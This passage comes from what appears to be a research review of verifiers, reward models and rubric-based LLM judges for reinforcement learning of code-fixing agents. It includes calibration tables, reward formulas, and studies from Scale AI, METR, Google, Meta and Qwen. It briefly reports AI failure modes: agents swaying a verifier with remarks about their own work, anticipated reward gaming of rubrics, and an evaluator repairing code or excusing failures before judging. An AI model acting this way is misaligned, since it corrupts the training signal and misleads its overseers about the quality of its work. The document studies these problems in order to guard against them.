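The rise between 2,000 and 5,000 examples is probably chance, which means that differences of several hundredths between two verifiers may be chance too.

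The team then kept the amount of data fixed and varied the ratio of correct to incorrect attempts.

| Correct : incorrect | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Max: AUC | Max: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

"Flash" and "Max" are the two Qwen3-Coder agents whose attempts the verifiers scored. The 2:1 ratio gave the highest AUC and the lowest calibration error for both, and the team adopted it. (They had too few correct attempts to try higher ratios.)

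Most of the effect on calibration probably comes from a difference in success rates between the training attempts and the attempts being scored. With a ratio of 1:8, only 11% of the training attempts are correct, so the verifier learns to predict a low chance of success, but Max resolves 67% of the issues. A verifier that gave all of Max's attempts a score of 0.11 would have a calibration error of 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and it hardly changes with the ratio. The explanation is incomplete, since it wrongly predicts that 1:1 would give the best calibration for Flash, which resolves 51.6% of the issues, and that 1:4 would be worse than 1:2.

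If this is right, a ratio of 2:1 suits agents that succeed about two thirds of the time and is no general rule. It also means that a team can correct the scores without retraining the verifier, by the same adjustment of the odds as for SWE-Gym's verifier:

$$\text{corrected odds} = \text{score's odds} \times \frac{\text{policy's odds of success}}{\text{odds in the training data}}$$

Max's odds of success are about 2 to 1. For a verifier trained at 1:8, the factor is therefore 2 divided by 1/8, or 16, which raises a score of 0.2 to 0.8. The factor has to change during reinforcement learning because the policy's success rate changes.

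Training the verifier on a mixture of the agent's own attempts and Claude's also helped. For both agents, the AUC was about 0.02 higher than with either kind alone. For Flash, the mixture cut the calibration error to 0.033, from 0.148 with only Flash's own attempts and 0.113 with only Claude's. For Max, the mixture's error of 0.082 was lower than the 0.145 with only Claude's attempts but slightly higher than the 0.067 with only Max's own.

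The evidence for mixing datasets is weaker. SWE-rebench, a large collection of real GitHub issues, gave the highest AUC for both agents when used alone. SWE-smith, which has automatically generated issues, gave low calibration errors of 0.033 and 0.039. But combining the two raised the calibration error to 0.138 for Flash and 0.107 for Max, higher than with either dataset alone. A mixture of these two and SWE-Gym lowered it to 0.067 and 0.033. The team chose a mixture drawn mostly from SWE-rebench.

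### Adding the score to the test result

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues used SWE-RM's score $s$ alongside the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the attempt is unfinished} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When $s$ is calculated from the probabilities of YES and NO, it lies strictly between 0 and 1. A passing attempt then earns between 1 and 2 and a failing one earns less than 1, so a failed attempt can't outscore a passing one. This design follows the advice of Masud and colleagues to avoid weighted sums in which a proxy's score can make up for failed tests. CWM's reward, which combines test results with textual similarity, also prevents a failed attempt from outscoring a passing one.

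The tests still have no influence when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts fail and SWE-RM gives them these scores:

| Score | Advantage with tests alone | Advantage with the mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | +1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.81 |

The verifier alone decides what training reinforces here, which helps only if the patch that scored 0.8 really is closer to a fix.

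The same happens when every attempt passes. With scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the correct patch that scored 0.5 gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if tests alone set the reward and it were the only one of the four to fail. This penalty is reasonable if the low score reflects a flaw that the tests missed, but harmful if the patch is merely unusual.

The guaranteed order also doesn't stop training from reinforcing failures in mixed groups. Suppose one attempt passes with a score of 0.3 and three fail with scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The rewards are 1.3, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.6. The passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.44, but the failed attempt that scored 0.8 also gets a positive advantage, +0.41. Under tests alone, that failed attempt would get −0.58.

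The 0.5 reduction is meant for attempts that end without a submission. It doesn't always make submitting the better choice, since an unfinished attempt with a score of 0.9 earns 0.4, more than a finished failure with a score of 0.2. The reward for unfinished attempts can determine whether training works. In *SWE-Master*, where unfinished attempts earned 0, the agent sometimes got stuck writing and changing its own tests without submitting. The average reward fell and training collapsed. The team then adjusted the reward according to why each attempt had stopped.

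### Tests, verifier or both

Shum and colleagues compared four rewards for training the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already undergone supervised training. The model made 16 attempts at each issue, each up to 100 steps long. They trained it with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages in the same way. After about 100 training steps, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 54.8% with the mixed reward and 51.8% with tests alone.

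With SWE-RM's score as the only reward, the policy improved faster at first than with tests, because even groups in which every attempt failed gave it something to learn from. Later it fell behind, which the team attributes to errors in the unverified scores. A badly calibrated verifier did far worse. The trained models also took four other benchmarks:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
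|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified came from combining SWE-RM with tests, not from SWE-RM alone. On the other four benchmarks, SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, and the combination did better than either.

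The three-point gap is only 15 issues, and chance could account for some of them. But the mixed reward also beat tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on every other benchmark, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The verifier's score may not explain the whole gain, because the mixed reward also penalized unfinished attempts, while the test reward was only 0 or 1. The team also used only fail-to-pass tests, as it had when labelling the verifier's training data, and a stricter set of tests might have narrowed the gap.

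The "badly calibrated" verifier in this comparison is a different model from A and B. Shum and colleagues trained it on only 5,000 attempts, all by Claude, with two incorrect attempts for every correct one. It selected patches about as well as the verifier it was compared with, but its AUC was lower and its calibration was worse. Its failure therefore confirms that selection performance is a poor guide to how well a verifier works for training, but doesn't show that poor calibration was the cause.

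### Results from other teams in 2026

Adding a graded score to the tests has since helped in a different design. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the policy compare pairs of its own failed attempts at an issue, using the reference patch as a guide. A program converted the comparisons into an adjustment between −0.15 and +0.15 and added it to the test reward. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the average resolve rate by 1.1 to 2.6 points over tests alone, for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

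The team also tested random bonuses of the same size, a control that SWE-RM's comparison lacks. The resolve rate was 30.9% with random bonuses, 31.0% with tests alone and 33.2% with the real bonuses, so the gain came from the content of the rankings and not just from breaking ties. Ranking only the failures worked as well as ranking both failures and successes (33.2% and 33.1%), while ranking only the successes gave 32.0%.

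The small bonus also avoids a weakness of SWE-RM's formula. If one of four attempts passes and the three failures get bonuses of +0.15, 0 and −0.15, the mean reward is 0.25. All three failures score below that, so training discourages all of them, but it discourages the one with the highest bonus least.

For a verifier used without tests, the most favourable result comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained a nine-billion-parameter agent against their Dockerless verifier.

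| Training stage | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Tests as the reward | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |
| Dockerless as the reward | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSWE's verifier as the reward | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |

The agent trained with Dockerless rewards scored within 1.3 points of the agent trained with test rewards on all three benchmarks, even though only the latter had working environments during training. However, reinforcement learning added little under either reward, so the scores were unlikely to differ much. Dockerless also uses the reference patch, which SWE-RM doesn't need.

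The result in the last row partly conflicts with verifier B's. In Zeng and colleagues' evaluation, DeepSWE's verifier had an AUC of 0.667, almost the same as B's 0.669, yet training against it didn't collapse, though it didn't help either. But Shum and colleagues measured DeepSWE's verifier on different attempts and got AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76. An AUC depends so much on the set of attempts that no published value can serve as a safe minimum, and verifiers can be compared only if they are scored on the same attempts.

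Sun and colleagues saw training collapse after about 20 steps when the reward model didn't reason before giving its verdict. This fits the general finding that a poor verifier can ruin training, but they measured the reward model's accuracy, so the collapse isn't specific evidence about calibration.

How many errors training can tolerate depends on the kind of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In one version, they reversed every result in a group with probability $p$, which reverses all the advantages in that group. On average, the policy then receives

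$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1 - 2p)A$$

With $p = 0.2$, the average signal is 60% as strong as before but still points in the right direction. The trained model's score stayed within one percentage point of the uncorrupted run for $p$ up to 0.2, and within about two points at 0.3. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, with a 95% interval at 0.2 from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. At 0.4, the score dropped substantially.

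Errors in individual attempts lowered the best score more than errors in whole groups. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with whole-group errors, compared with 0.900 with clean tests.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results. Using a model with 30 billion parameters gave a best score of 0.871, but using one with 4 billion gave only 0.704, much lower than any of the scores with 10% random errors. They ran each judge only once and did not isolate the cause. One likely reason is that random errors vary each time and partly cancel out, while a model's errors tend to recur, as R4P's did.

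A verifier that has learned almost nothing can still have respectable accuracy if most of the attempts it judges are successes. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier in two stages and tested it on 43,445 attempts. Its accuracy was 66% after supervised training and 78% after reinforcement learning. However, 66% of the test attempts were successes, so accepting every attempt would also have given 66% accuracy. The final verifier still accepted 36% of the failed attempts. Its accuracy was 82% on issues from SWE-smith but 62% on issues from R2E-Gym, where accepting every attempt would have given 68%. Hu and Chong leave its use as a training reward to future work.

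### What to check before training

These results suggest running the checks that need the least computation first. All but the last two checks use a single batch of attempts.

1. Sample at least eight attempts per issue from the policy that will go into training, on a few hundred issues that the verifier has never seen, and run the tests on them. Make sure that nearly all the attempts fit into the verifier's context window.
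2. Compare the verifier's accuracy with that of accepting every attempt, separately for each dataset, and count how many failed attempts it catches. Drop any dataset on which the verifier does no better than accepting everything.
3. Compute the AUC within each issue and average it. If the result is near 0.5, the verifier can't guide group-relative training, however high its AUC across all issues.
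4. Correct the scores for the policy's success rate, then compare average scores with pass rates in ten bins. Large remaining gaps matter most if the reward adds the score to a test result or cuts it off at a threshold.
5. Put the scores through the exact reward formula and calculate the advantages. Count the wrong attempts with a positive advantage and the correct ones with a negative advantage. In groups where everything failed, have an engineer read the patches that training would reinforce and judge whether they are closer to a fix than the rest.
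6. Train for a short time, and keep running the tests on a sample of the new attempts. Twenty steps are too few, since the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw began only after that. Stop if the verifier's scores rise while the pass rate doesn't, or if the attempts suddenly get much shorter.
7. Repeat the first five checks on attempts by the partly trained policy. The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, and a verifier that ranked the original policy's attempts well may rank the new ones badly.

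## Judging a finished patch against a written rubric

Unlike a learned verifier, an LLM judge needs only a prompt. But if the prompt only asks whether a patch is correct, the judge's standard can shift from one patch to the next. A rubric fixes the standard once per issue, and the judge then answers the same small questions about every patch for that issue. There is little research on LLM judges for patches. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering up to August 2025, and only five of them covered code patches.

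### Writing the rubric

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, gives the fullest procedure, which divides the work between two models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as an agent, receives the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It has 30 turns to search and read the code, and it writes a list of criteria that a good patch should meet. It has no access to the hidden tests, the reference patch or the repository's history. GPT-5 then marks each patch against the list.

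The criteria fall under four headings:

| Heading | Number of criteria | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| File Change | 4–8 | The edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary |
| Spec Alignment | 3–6 | The patch does what the issue asks |
| Integrity | 3–6 | The patch doesn't weaken tests, rename things wholesale or change dependencies |
| Runtime | 3–6 | The changed code would behave properly when run |

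Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (essential). The judge gives it a mark $s_i$ of 0 or 1, and the patch's score is the weighted share of criteria that it meets:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The agent's instructions require each criterion to check a single thing and to name the actual files or functions involved. A criterion also has to make sense alone, because the judge sees only the issue, the patch and the criterion it is marking. The judge never sees the trajectory. Raghavendra and colleagues left it out partly because R2E-Gym's verifier had been swayed by agents' remarks about their own work. (Other rubrics do mark the agent's conduct.)

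### Four patches for the duration bug

A rubric for the duration bug might include these five criteria. The table shows the marks for four patches. The first is the developer's fix. The second, "halves only", changes the number pattern to accept ".5" but no other decimal. The third, "no pattern", drops the pattern and treats the last character as the unit and the rest as the number. This is also a correct fix for these inputs. The fourth adds a space to the end of the faulty line.

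| Criterion | Weight | Developer's fix | Halves only | No pattern | Added space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the number pattern in `parse_duration` (File Change) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns 5400 for "1.5h" (Spec Alignment) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves the existing tests unchanged (Integrity) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Still returns 7200 for "2h" (Runtime) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns 4500 for "1.25h" (Runtime) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
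| Score | | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

The halves-only patch would pass a test suite whose only new test is "1.5h", but it loses points under the rubric if the judge can work out from the pattern alone what happens to "1.25h". The correct fix without a pattern gets the same score, because the first criterion is written for one particular way of fixing the bug. If the four patches formed a group in group-relative training, these two would each get an advantage of +0.29. The weights can matter as much as the criteria. Lowering the first criterion's weight to 1 would put the two patches in the right order, with 0.91 for the correct fix and 0.82 for the wrong one.

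The added space scores 0.42 without fixing anything, since two of the criteria only require the patch not to break something. An empty patch would score the same. Real rubrics also give credit for not breaking things. Patches that failed the hidden tests often scored around 0.4 to 0.5, and they usually did well under Integrity. Patches that passed mostly scored between 0.85 and 1.

### How well rubrics select patches

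Raghavendra and colleagues tested the rubrics by best-of-16 selection on SWE-bench Verified, with attempts from two open models.

| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5 asked whether the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
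| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric beat a plain question to the same judge by 3.5 and 4.0 percentage points. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so either gap alone could be partly chance, but the rubric came first with both models. Sonnet's tests did worse than its rubrics, perhaps because a test has to run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones. A simple combination of tests and rubrics did better than either alone.

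The rubric scores predicted whether Qwen3-32B's attempts passed the hidden tests with an AUC of 0.886. This figure seems to pool attempts at different issues, so part of it may come from telling easy issues from hard ones. The hidden tests are also an imperfect standard because, as OpenAI points out, developers write them to validate one specific change.

Reading the repository makes the criteria more specific. For one issue, the rubric Sonnet wrote from the issue text alone specified a change to the file "that contains HTML generation logic". After searching the code, Sonnet specified a change to the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py`. Writing rubrics without repository access lowered the resolve rate by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The drop left Qwen3-32B at 36.6%, slightly below its rate with the plain question, so reading the code accounted for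 the rubric's whole advantage for that model and about a third of it for Qwen3-Coder.

The choice of rubric writer matters far more than the choice of judge, which makes little difference once the rubric exists. As judges of Qwen3-Coder's attempts, GPT-5-mini reached 52.6% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 55.0%. Rubrics written by the best models of the time all gave about 54%, but those written by Qwen3-Coder itself gave about 45%, less than GPT-5 achieved with no rubric. This could be a problem for anyone training a frontier model, who has no stronger model to write the rubric.

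Smaller models can learn to write better rubrics. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 examples of Sonnet writing rubrics, and it then selected patches better than a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned as a YES/NO verifier. It also did so without the test results for 4,696 patches that the verifier's training data required.

Writing a rubric cost about $0.25 per issue and marking each patch cost $0.003, for a total of $0.29 per issue with 16 patches. The same total was $0.52 with Sonnet's tests and $0.74 with its reference patches. At these prices, a training step of 64 issues with eight attempts each would cost about $16 for the rubrics and $1.50 for the marking. Later steps on the same issues could reuse the rubrics.

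The marking is also consistent. GPT-5 marked 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, and the marks varied for only two. They varied for nine of 100 criteria written by Qwen3-32B. R4P's repeated mistakes showed that consistent marks can still be wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested rubrics only for selection. They leave training to future work, where they expect problems including reward gaming and a policy that changes during training. This gap is important because a rubric from a stronger model would be more useful for training a weaker model than for selecting among its patches. Sonnet 4.5 was near the top of the benchmark at the time and could probably have resolved more issues by submitting its own patches than by helping a weaker model choose.

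### When the tests pass a patch and the rubric doesn't

A rubric that only reproduced the test results would be useful mainly because it needs no test environment. Patches that pass the hidden tests but still score badly on the rubric are more interesting.

One of the paper's examples is a bug in matplotlib, a plotting library. Saving a figure with an inset (a small plot inside a larger one) could crash because the code that positions the inset ran without the object it needed for measuring. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of zero size when that object was missing. This stopped the crash and passed every hidden test, but the saved figure's layout now ignored the inset, which violated criteria about keeping the inset's size and position.

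To see how typical this is, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review the rubric judgements for a sample of 100 issues, this time with access to the hidden tests and the reference patch. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, GPT-5 rated 54% of the failed criteria as useful. Most of these identified a cause the patch had left in place or an edge case it didn't handle. GPT-5 rated the other 46% as spurious because they required one particular implementation, repeated another criterion, or conflicted with the issue or the tests.

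These figures are one model's judgement of its own marks, made with more reasoning time and more information. No person checked the split. If it is roughly right, nearly half of what a rubric deducts from test-passing patches is noise that penalises unusual solutions.

One published rubric for Django confines the fix to lines 1218–1230 of a particular file. The matplotlib rubric above requires twice, in different words, that the patch set a certain attribute before a certain call, so a sound fix that works differently loses marks twice. In a third rubric, one criterion allows a fix in either of two classes, but another requires a change to the file that contains only one of them. Even the developers' own patches averaged 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics, losing marks mainly under File Change.

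### What maintainers would merge

A better measure is the judgement of the code's maintainers. The largest test of this kind is *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR hired four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub much as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They could not run the projects' automated checks, and METR told them not to penalise a patch for lacking tests.

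The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a rate of 34% would become 34 / 68 = 50%. The maintainers turned down between half and two thirds of the AI patches that had passed the tests, and the adjustment lowers this to about half.

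Their reasons included poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Claude models.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the tests. Only one issue had a failed patch that a maintainer would merge. In this sample, the tests were too lenient far more often than they were too strict. OpenAI's audit found many overly strict tests, but it covered only problems that a strong model kept failing.

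The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and the share of unmergeable patches may well have changed since. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR expects better prompting to remove many of the faults, and draws no conclusion about what the models are capable of. But training on test results, or on a verifier that predicted them perfectly, would not teach an agent to avoid those faults, because the reward would be the same with or without them.

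An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), listed the faults in more detail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large, strict projects, and its code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches and found none that could be merged as is. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one didn't do what the issue asked. METR roughly estimated that these four patches needed an average of 26 more minutes of work.

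Most of these faults don't clearly fit under Scale AI's four headings, which cover where the patch makes changes and what the code does, but not whether the code is documented or easy to read. Some individual rubrics do include a criterion for adding a new test. A team that wants mergeable patches would have to add headings for the other faults, and nobody has yet shown that a judge scores such criteria the way maintainers would.

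### Whether a judge rejects the right patches

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared a rubric judge with human reviewers on bugs that sanitizers had found in Google's code. Sanitizers detect faults such as data races and uninitialised values while a program runs. An agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs, and 504 of the 1,000 patches passed the test that reproduced the bug. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 219 of those 504 (43.5%).

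Some of the 43.5% of passing patches that the judge rejected may still fix the bug, because about 61% of the rejections were for breaking a specific requirement in the rubric, such as a rule about memory management or coding style. The judge rejected the remaining 39%, or about 86 patches, for more serious faults, such as hiding the symptom, fixing only part of the problem or introducing a new one. The judge was sometimes plainly wrong, as when it rejected five patches for compilation errors although all five had compiled and passed the test.

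For the human check, three of the paper's authors independently labelled 115 of the passing patches and then settled their disagreements by discussion. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted (44 patches) | 41 | 3 |
| People rejected (71 patches) | 22 | 49 |

Of the judge's 52 rejections, 49 were correct. Its main error was accepting too many patches, since people had rejected more than a third of those it accepted. If the sample is representative, the 219 rejections are more likely to be too few than too many. The three reviewers had initially disagreed on 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly accepted. On the 81 patches where the reviewers had agreed from the start, 80% of the judge's acceptances were correct, compared with 65% overall.

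The human reviewers used the same rubrics as the judge, so the check measures how faithfully the judge applies a rubric, not whether the rubric has the right criteria. This matters because verdicts depended heavily on the rubric in a preliminary experiment. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Three reviewers who each wrote their own rubric for the same bugs reached a kappa of only 0.31. Agreement was higher between two reviewers who shared a rubric (0.53 to 0.84) than between a single reviewer's verdicts on the same patches under two different rubrics (0.35 to 0.49). Similar differences in criteria may also explain why METR's maintainers turned down a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged.

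For the main experiment, Gemini drafted each rubric from the bug report and the developer's fix, and engineers then revised it. They changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by cutting. They most often cut needless constraints such as "changes must be minimal". In ten rubrics, they loosened requirements that only a copy of the developer's fix could meet.

The editing made a large difference.

| What the judge received | Good patches accepted | Accepted patches that were good | Kappa with human verdicts |
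|---|---|---|---|
| Edited rubric | 93% | 65% | 0.57 |
| Unedited rubric | 66% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Developer's fix, no rubric | 84% | 56% | 0.39 |

With unedited rubrics, the judge rejected a third of the good patches, and overall it agreed with people no better than when it had only the developer's fix for comparison. Scale AI's rubrics are also unedited, and their largest heading, File Change, includes the same demands for minimal edits that Google's engineers kept deleting. However, Scale AI's agent never sees the developer's fix, so it can't copy requirements from it. Anyone planning to train on such rubrics could first edit a few dozen, then adjust the rubric writer's prompt to avoid the kinds of requirements they removed.

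### A judge in daily use at Meta

A judge can be useful in a company's workflow and still be a poor reward. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs code after a test starts to fail. Once a patch makes the test pass, a Llama-based judge decides whether a human reviewer should see it. The judge's prompt contains ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones instead of a rubric for the specific bug.

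Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches to test the judge. They found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge caught 72 of the 187 bad patches and wrongly discarded 11 of the 57 good ones. (The paper's table of results has the labels of the two classes the wrong way round, but the counts are clear.)

When the judge rejected a patch, it was right 87% of the time, but random rejections would have been right 77% of the time because 77% of all the patches were bad. Using the judge would raise the proportion of acceptable patches among those reaching reviewers from 23% to 29%. This makes it useful for Meta's goal of saving reviewers some wasted time while losing few good patches.

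Meta's judge would be a weak reward. It accepts 81% of good patches and 61% of bad ones, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.60. In group-relative training, it would often give a good and a bad patch the same reward. The same calculation gives an AUC of 0.81 for Google's judge, though on different patches and with a newer model.

Between February and April 2025, the agent sent 1,589 patches for review, and engineers merged 405 of them, or 25.5%. Maddila and colleagues credit the judge and the other checks with keeping poor patches away from reviewers, but they did not run the system without the judge, so its contribution is unknown. A rejected patch wasn't always a bad one. In a sample of 100 comments from engineers, 47 concerned tests that someone had already fixed or that failed only intermittently. In another 19, engineers said that a partly correct patch had been a useful starting point,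 which supports graded scores over a simple yes or no.

Graded scores need checking on individual attempts, because errors that cancel out over hundreds of tasks don't cancel out within a group of eight attempts at one task. *The Verification Horizon* describes a rubric judge for web pages that scored the work of eight models on 671 tasks from source code and screenshots. Its ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Ties may account for part of the disagreement.

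### Judging a whole repository

In some tasks, an agent must build a complete project from a written specification. The specification leaves most of the design open, so tests written in advance can't cover every implementation, and a rubric can't be tied to particular files and functions. The Qwen Team uses an agent to evaluate these projects. It breaks the specification into a checklist, inspects the finished repository against each item, and reports the share of items passed and an overall score.

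The Qwen Team developed the evaluator on 104 tasks from the NL2Repo benchmark, with up to four repositories per task from different models, and used the original project's test suite as an approximate ground truth. The first version was meant to be an execution-free judge that checked code by reading it. The team found that it passed plausible code that didn't work, and from the first revision onwards the evaluator wrote and ran its own tests. All published scores therefore come from versions that execute code.

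Each of the next revisions addressed a different failure.

| Prompt | What the revision addressed | Picked the best repository | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The evaluator only read the code, or ran a few trivial tests | 57.9% | 0.379 |
| v2 | It tested single functions and missed projects that couldn't even start | 63.9% | 0.420 |
| v3 | It repaired the code before judging it, relied on the repository's own tests, or made excuses for failures | 62.4% | 0.440 |
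| v4 | It read so much code that it lost track of the relevant parts | 67.4% | 0.473 |
| v5 | Nothing new; the prompt added long lists of forbidden commands and further procedures | 59.6% | 0.471 |

The failures that v3 addressed can affect any judge that can edit and run code. A judge that fixes a missing import before running the program will report that the program works. The safeguard is to give the judge a copy of the repository and discard its changes.

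The most detailed prompt, v5, picked the best repository less often than v4, and its scores correlated less well with the tests (0.541 against 0.598). The Qwen Team attributes this to the model, Qwen-Plus, being unable to follow so many rules at once. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. The 7.8-point drop in how often it picked the best repository is about eight tasks out of 104, Kendall's tau barely changed, and a newer Qwen model's accuracy varied by about ten points between runs with the same prompt. It is safer to conclude that the extra rules didn't help. A stronger model might handle more of them. With the v4 prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best repository 70.4% of the time and reached a tau of 0.579.

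The team relied on the overall score because checklist items differ in importance, which Scale AI handles with weights. The overall score followed the test results more closely than the checklist did under prompts v4 and v5, but less closely under the first three. Both are worth recording and comparing after every change to the prompt.

The team then used an evaluator to choose training data. A strong model built repositories from specifications, the evaluator scored them, and a smaller model learned by imitating the attempts that scored at least 8. Before training, the smaller model scored 11.4 on the benchmark.

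| Training data | Attempts | Best score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.6 |
| Attempts the evaluator scored 8 or higher | 9,139 | 23.5 |
| All attempts, unfiltered | 19,050 | 24.8 |

For the same amount of data, the evaluator's selection added 1.9 points, but training for longer on everything added more. Choosing examples to imitate is easier than providing a reward, because a filter may discard good attempts as long as most of what it keeps is good. For reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team wants an evaluator that ranks attempts consistently and spreads its scores out. An evaluator that ranks better doesn't always filter better. Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked repositories much better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a tau of 0.553 against 0.420, yet the repositories that DeepSeek scored at 8 or higher did slightly better on the real tests.

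## Scoring how the agent worked and how users responded

Tests and rubrics for finished patches apply only to the code that an agent submits, and agents can reach similar code in very different ways. Suppose three attempts at the duration bug go like this:

| What the agent does | Tests | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a script that reproduces the bug, corrects the pattern, then reruns the script and the existing tests | Pass | +0.71 |
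| Tries three times to open a file that doesn't exist, breaks the module with a bad edit, repairs it, then corrects the pattern | Pass | +0.71 |
| Writes the same script and corrects the same line, but breaks an old behaviour that only a hidden test checks | Fail | −1.41 |

Group-relative training reinforces the wasted steps in the messy attempt as strongly as the useful steps in the careful one. It also discourages every step of the failed attempt, including the script that reproduced the bug. Long attempts leave room for many mistakes that the agent later corrects. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that such mistakes barely lower the agent's chance of passing, so a test-based reward does little to remove them.

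There are two ways to train with a score for the agent's conduct. A team can use the score to select a fixed set of attempts and fine-tune the policy to imitate them. It can also make the score part of the reward in online reinforcement learning, where the policy produces new attempts after every update and can learn to exploit the score's flaws.

### Choosing each step for the agent to imitate

Huang and colleagues, working with ByteDance's Seed group, used their score to build a collection of attempts for imitation. They call the scorer a generative reward model. It is an LLM judge, Seed-1.6-thinking, with no special training on agents' attempts at software issues, and it intervenes while the agent is still working:

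1. The policy proposes several possible next actions from the same point in an attempt.
2. The judge reads the issue, the history so far and the reference patch, and gives each action 0 to 4 points on four criteria with equal weights.
3. A program executes the action with the highest average and discards the others.
4. When the attempt ends, the tests run. The attempt joins the training set only if it passes.

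Here is how the judge might score three actions after the agent has read `parse_duration`:

| Criterion | Reopen the same file | Write a script that reproduces the bug | Edit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow: completes a missing step in a prescribed sequence | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Information: produces useful evidence or progress | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Strategy: uses what the agent knows to get closer to a fix | 0 | 3 | 4 |
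| Errors: avoids mistakes and repetition | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The script scores higher even if the agent already knows the right edit, because the workflow criterion strongly favours tests and reproduction scripts that the agent hasn't yet run.

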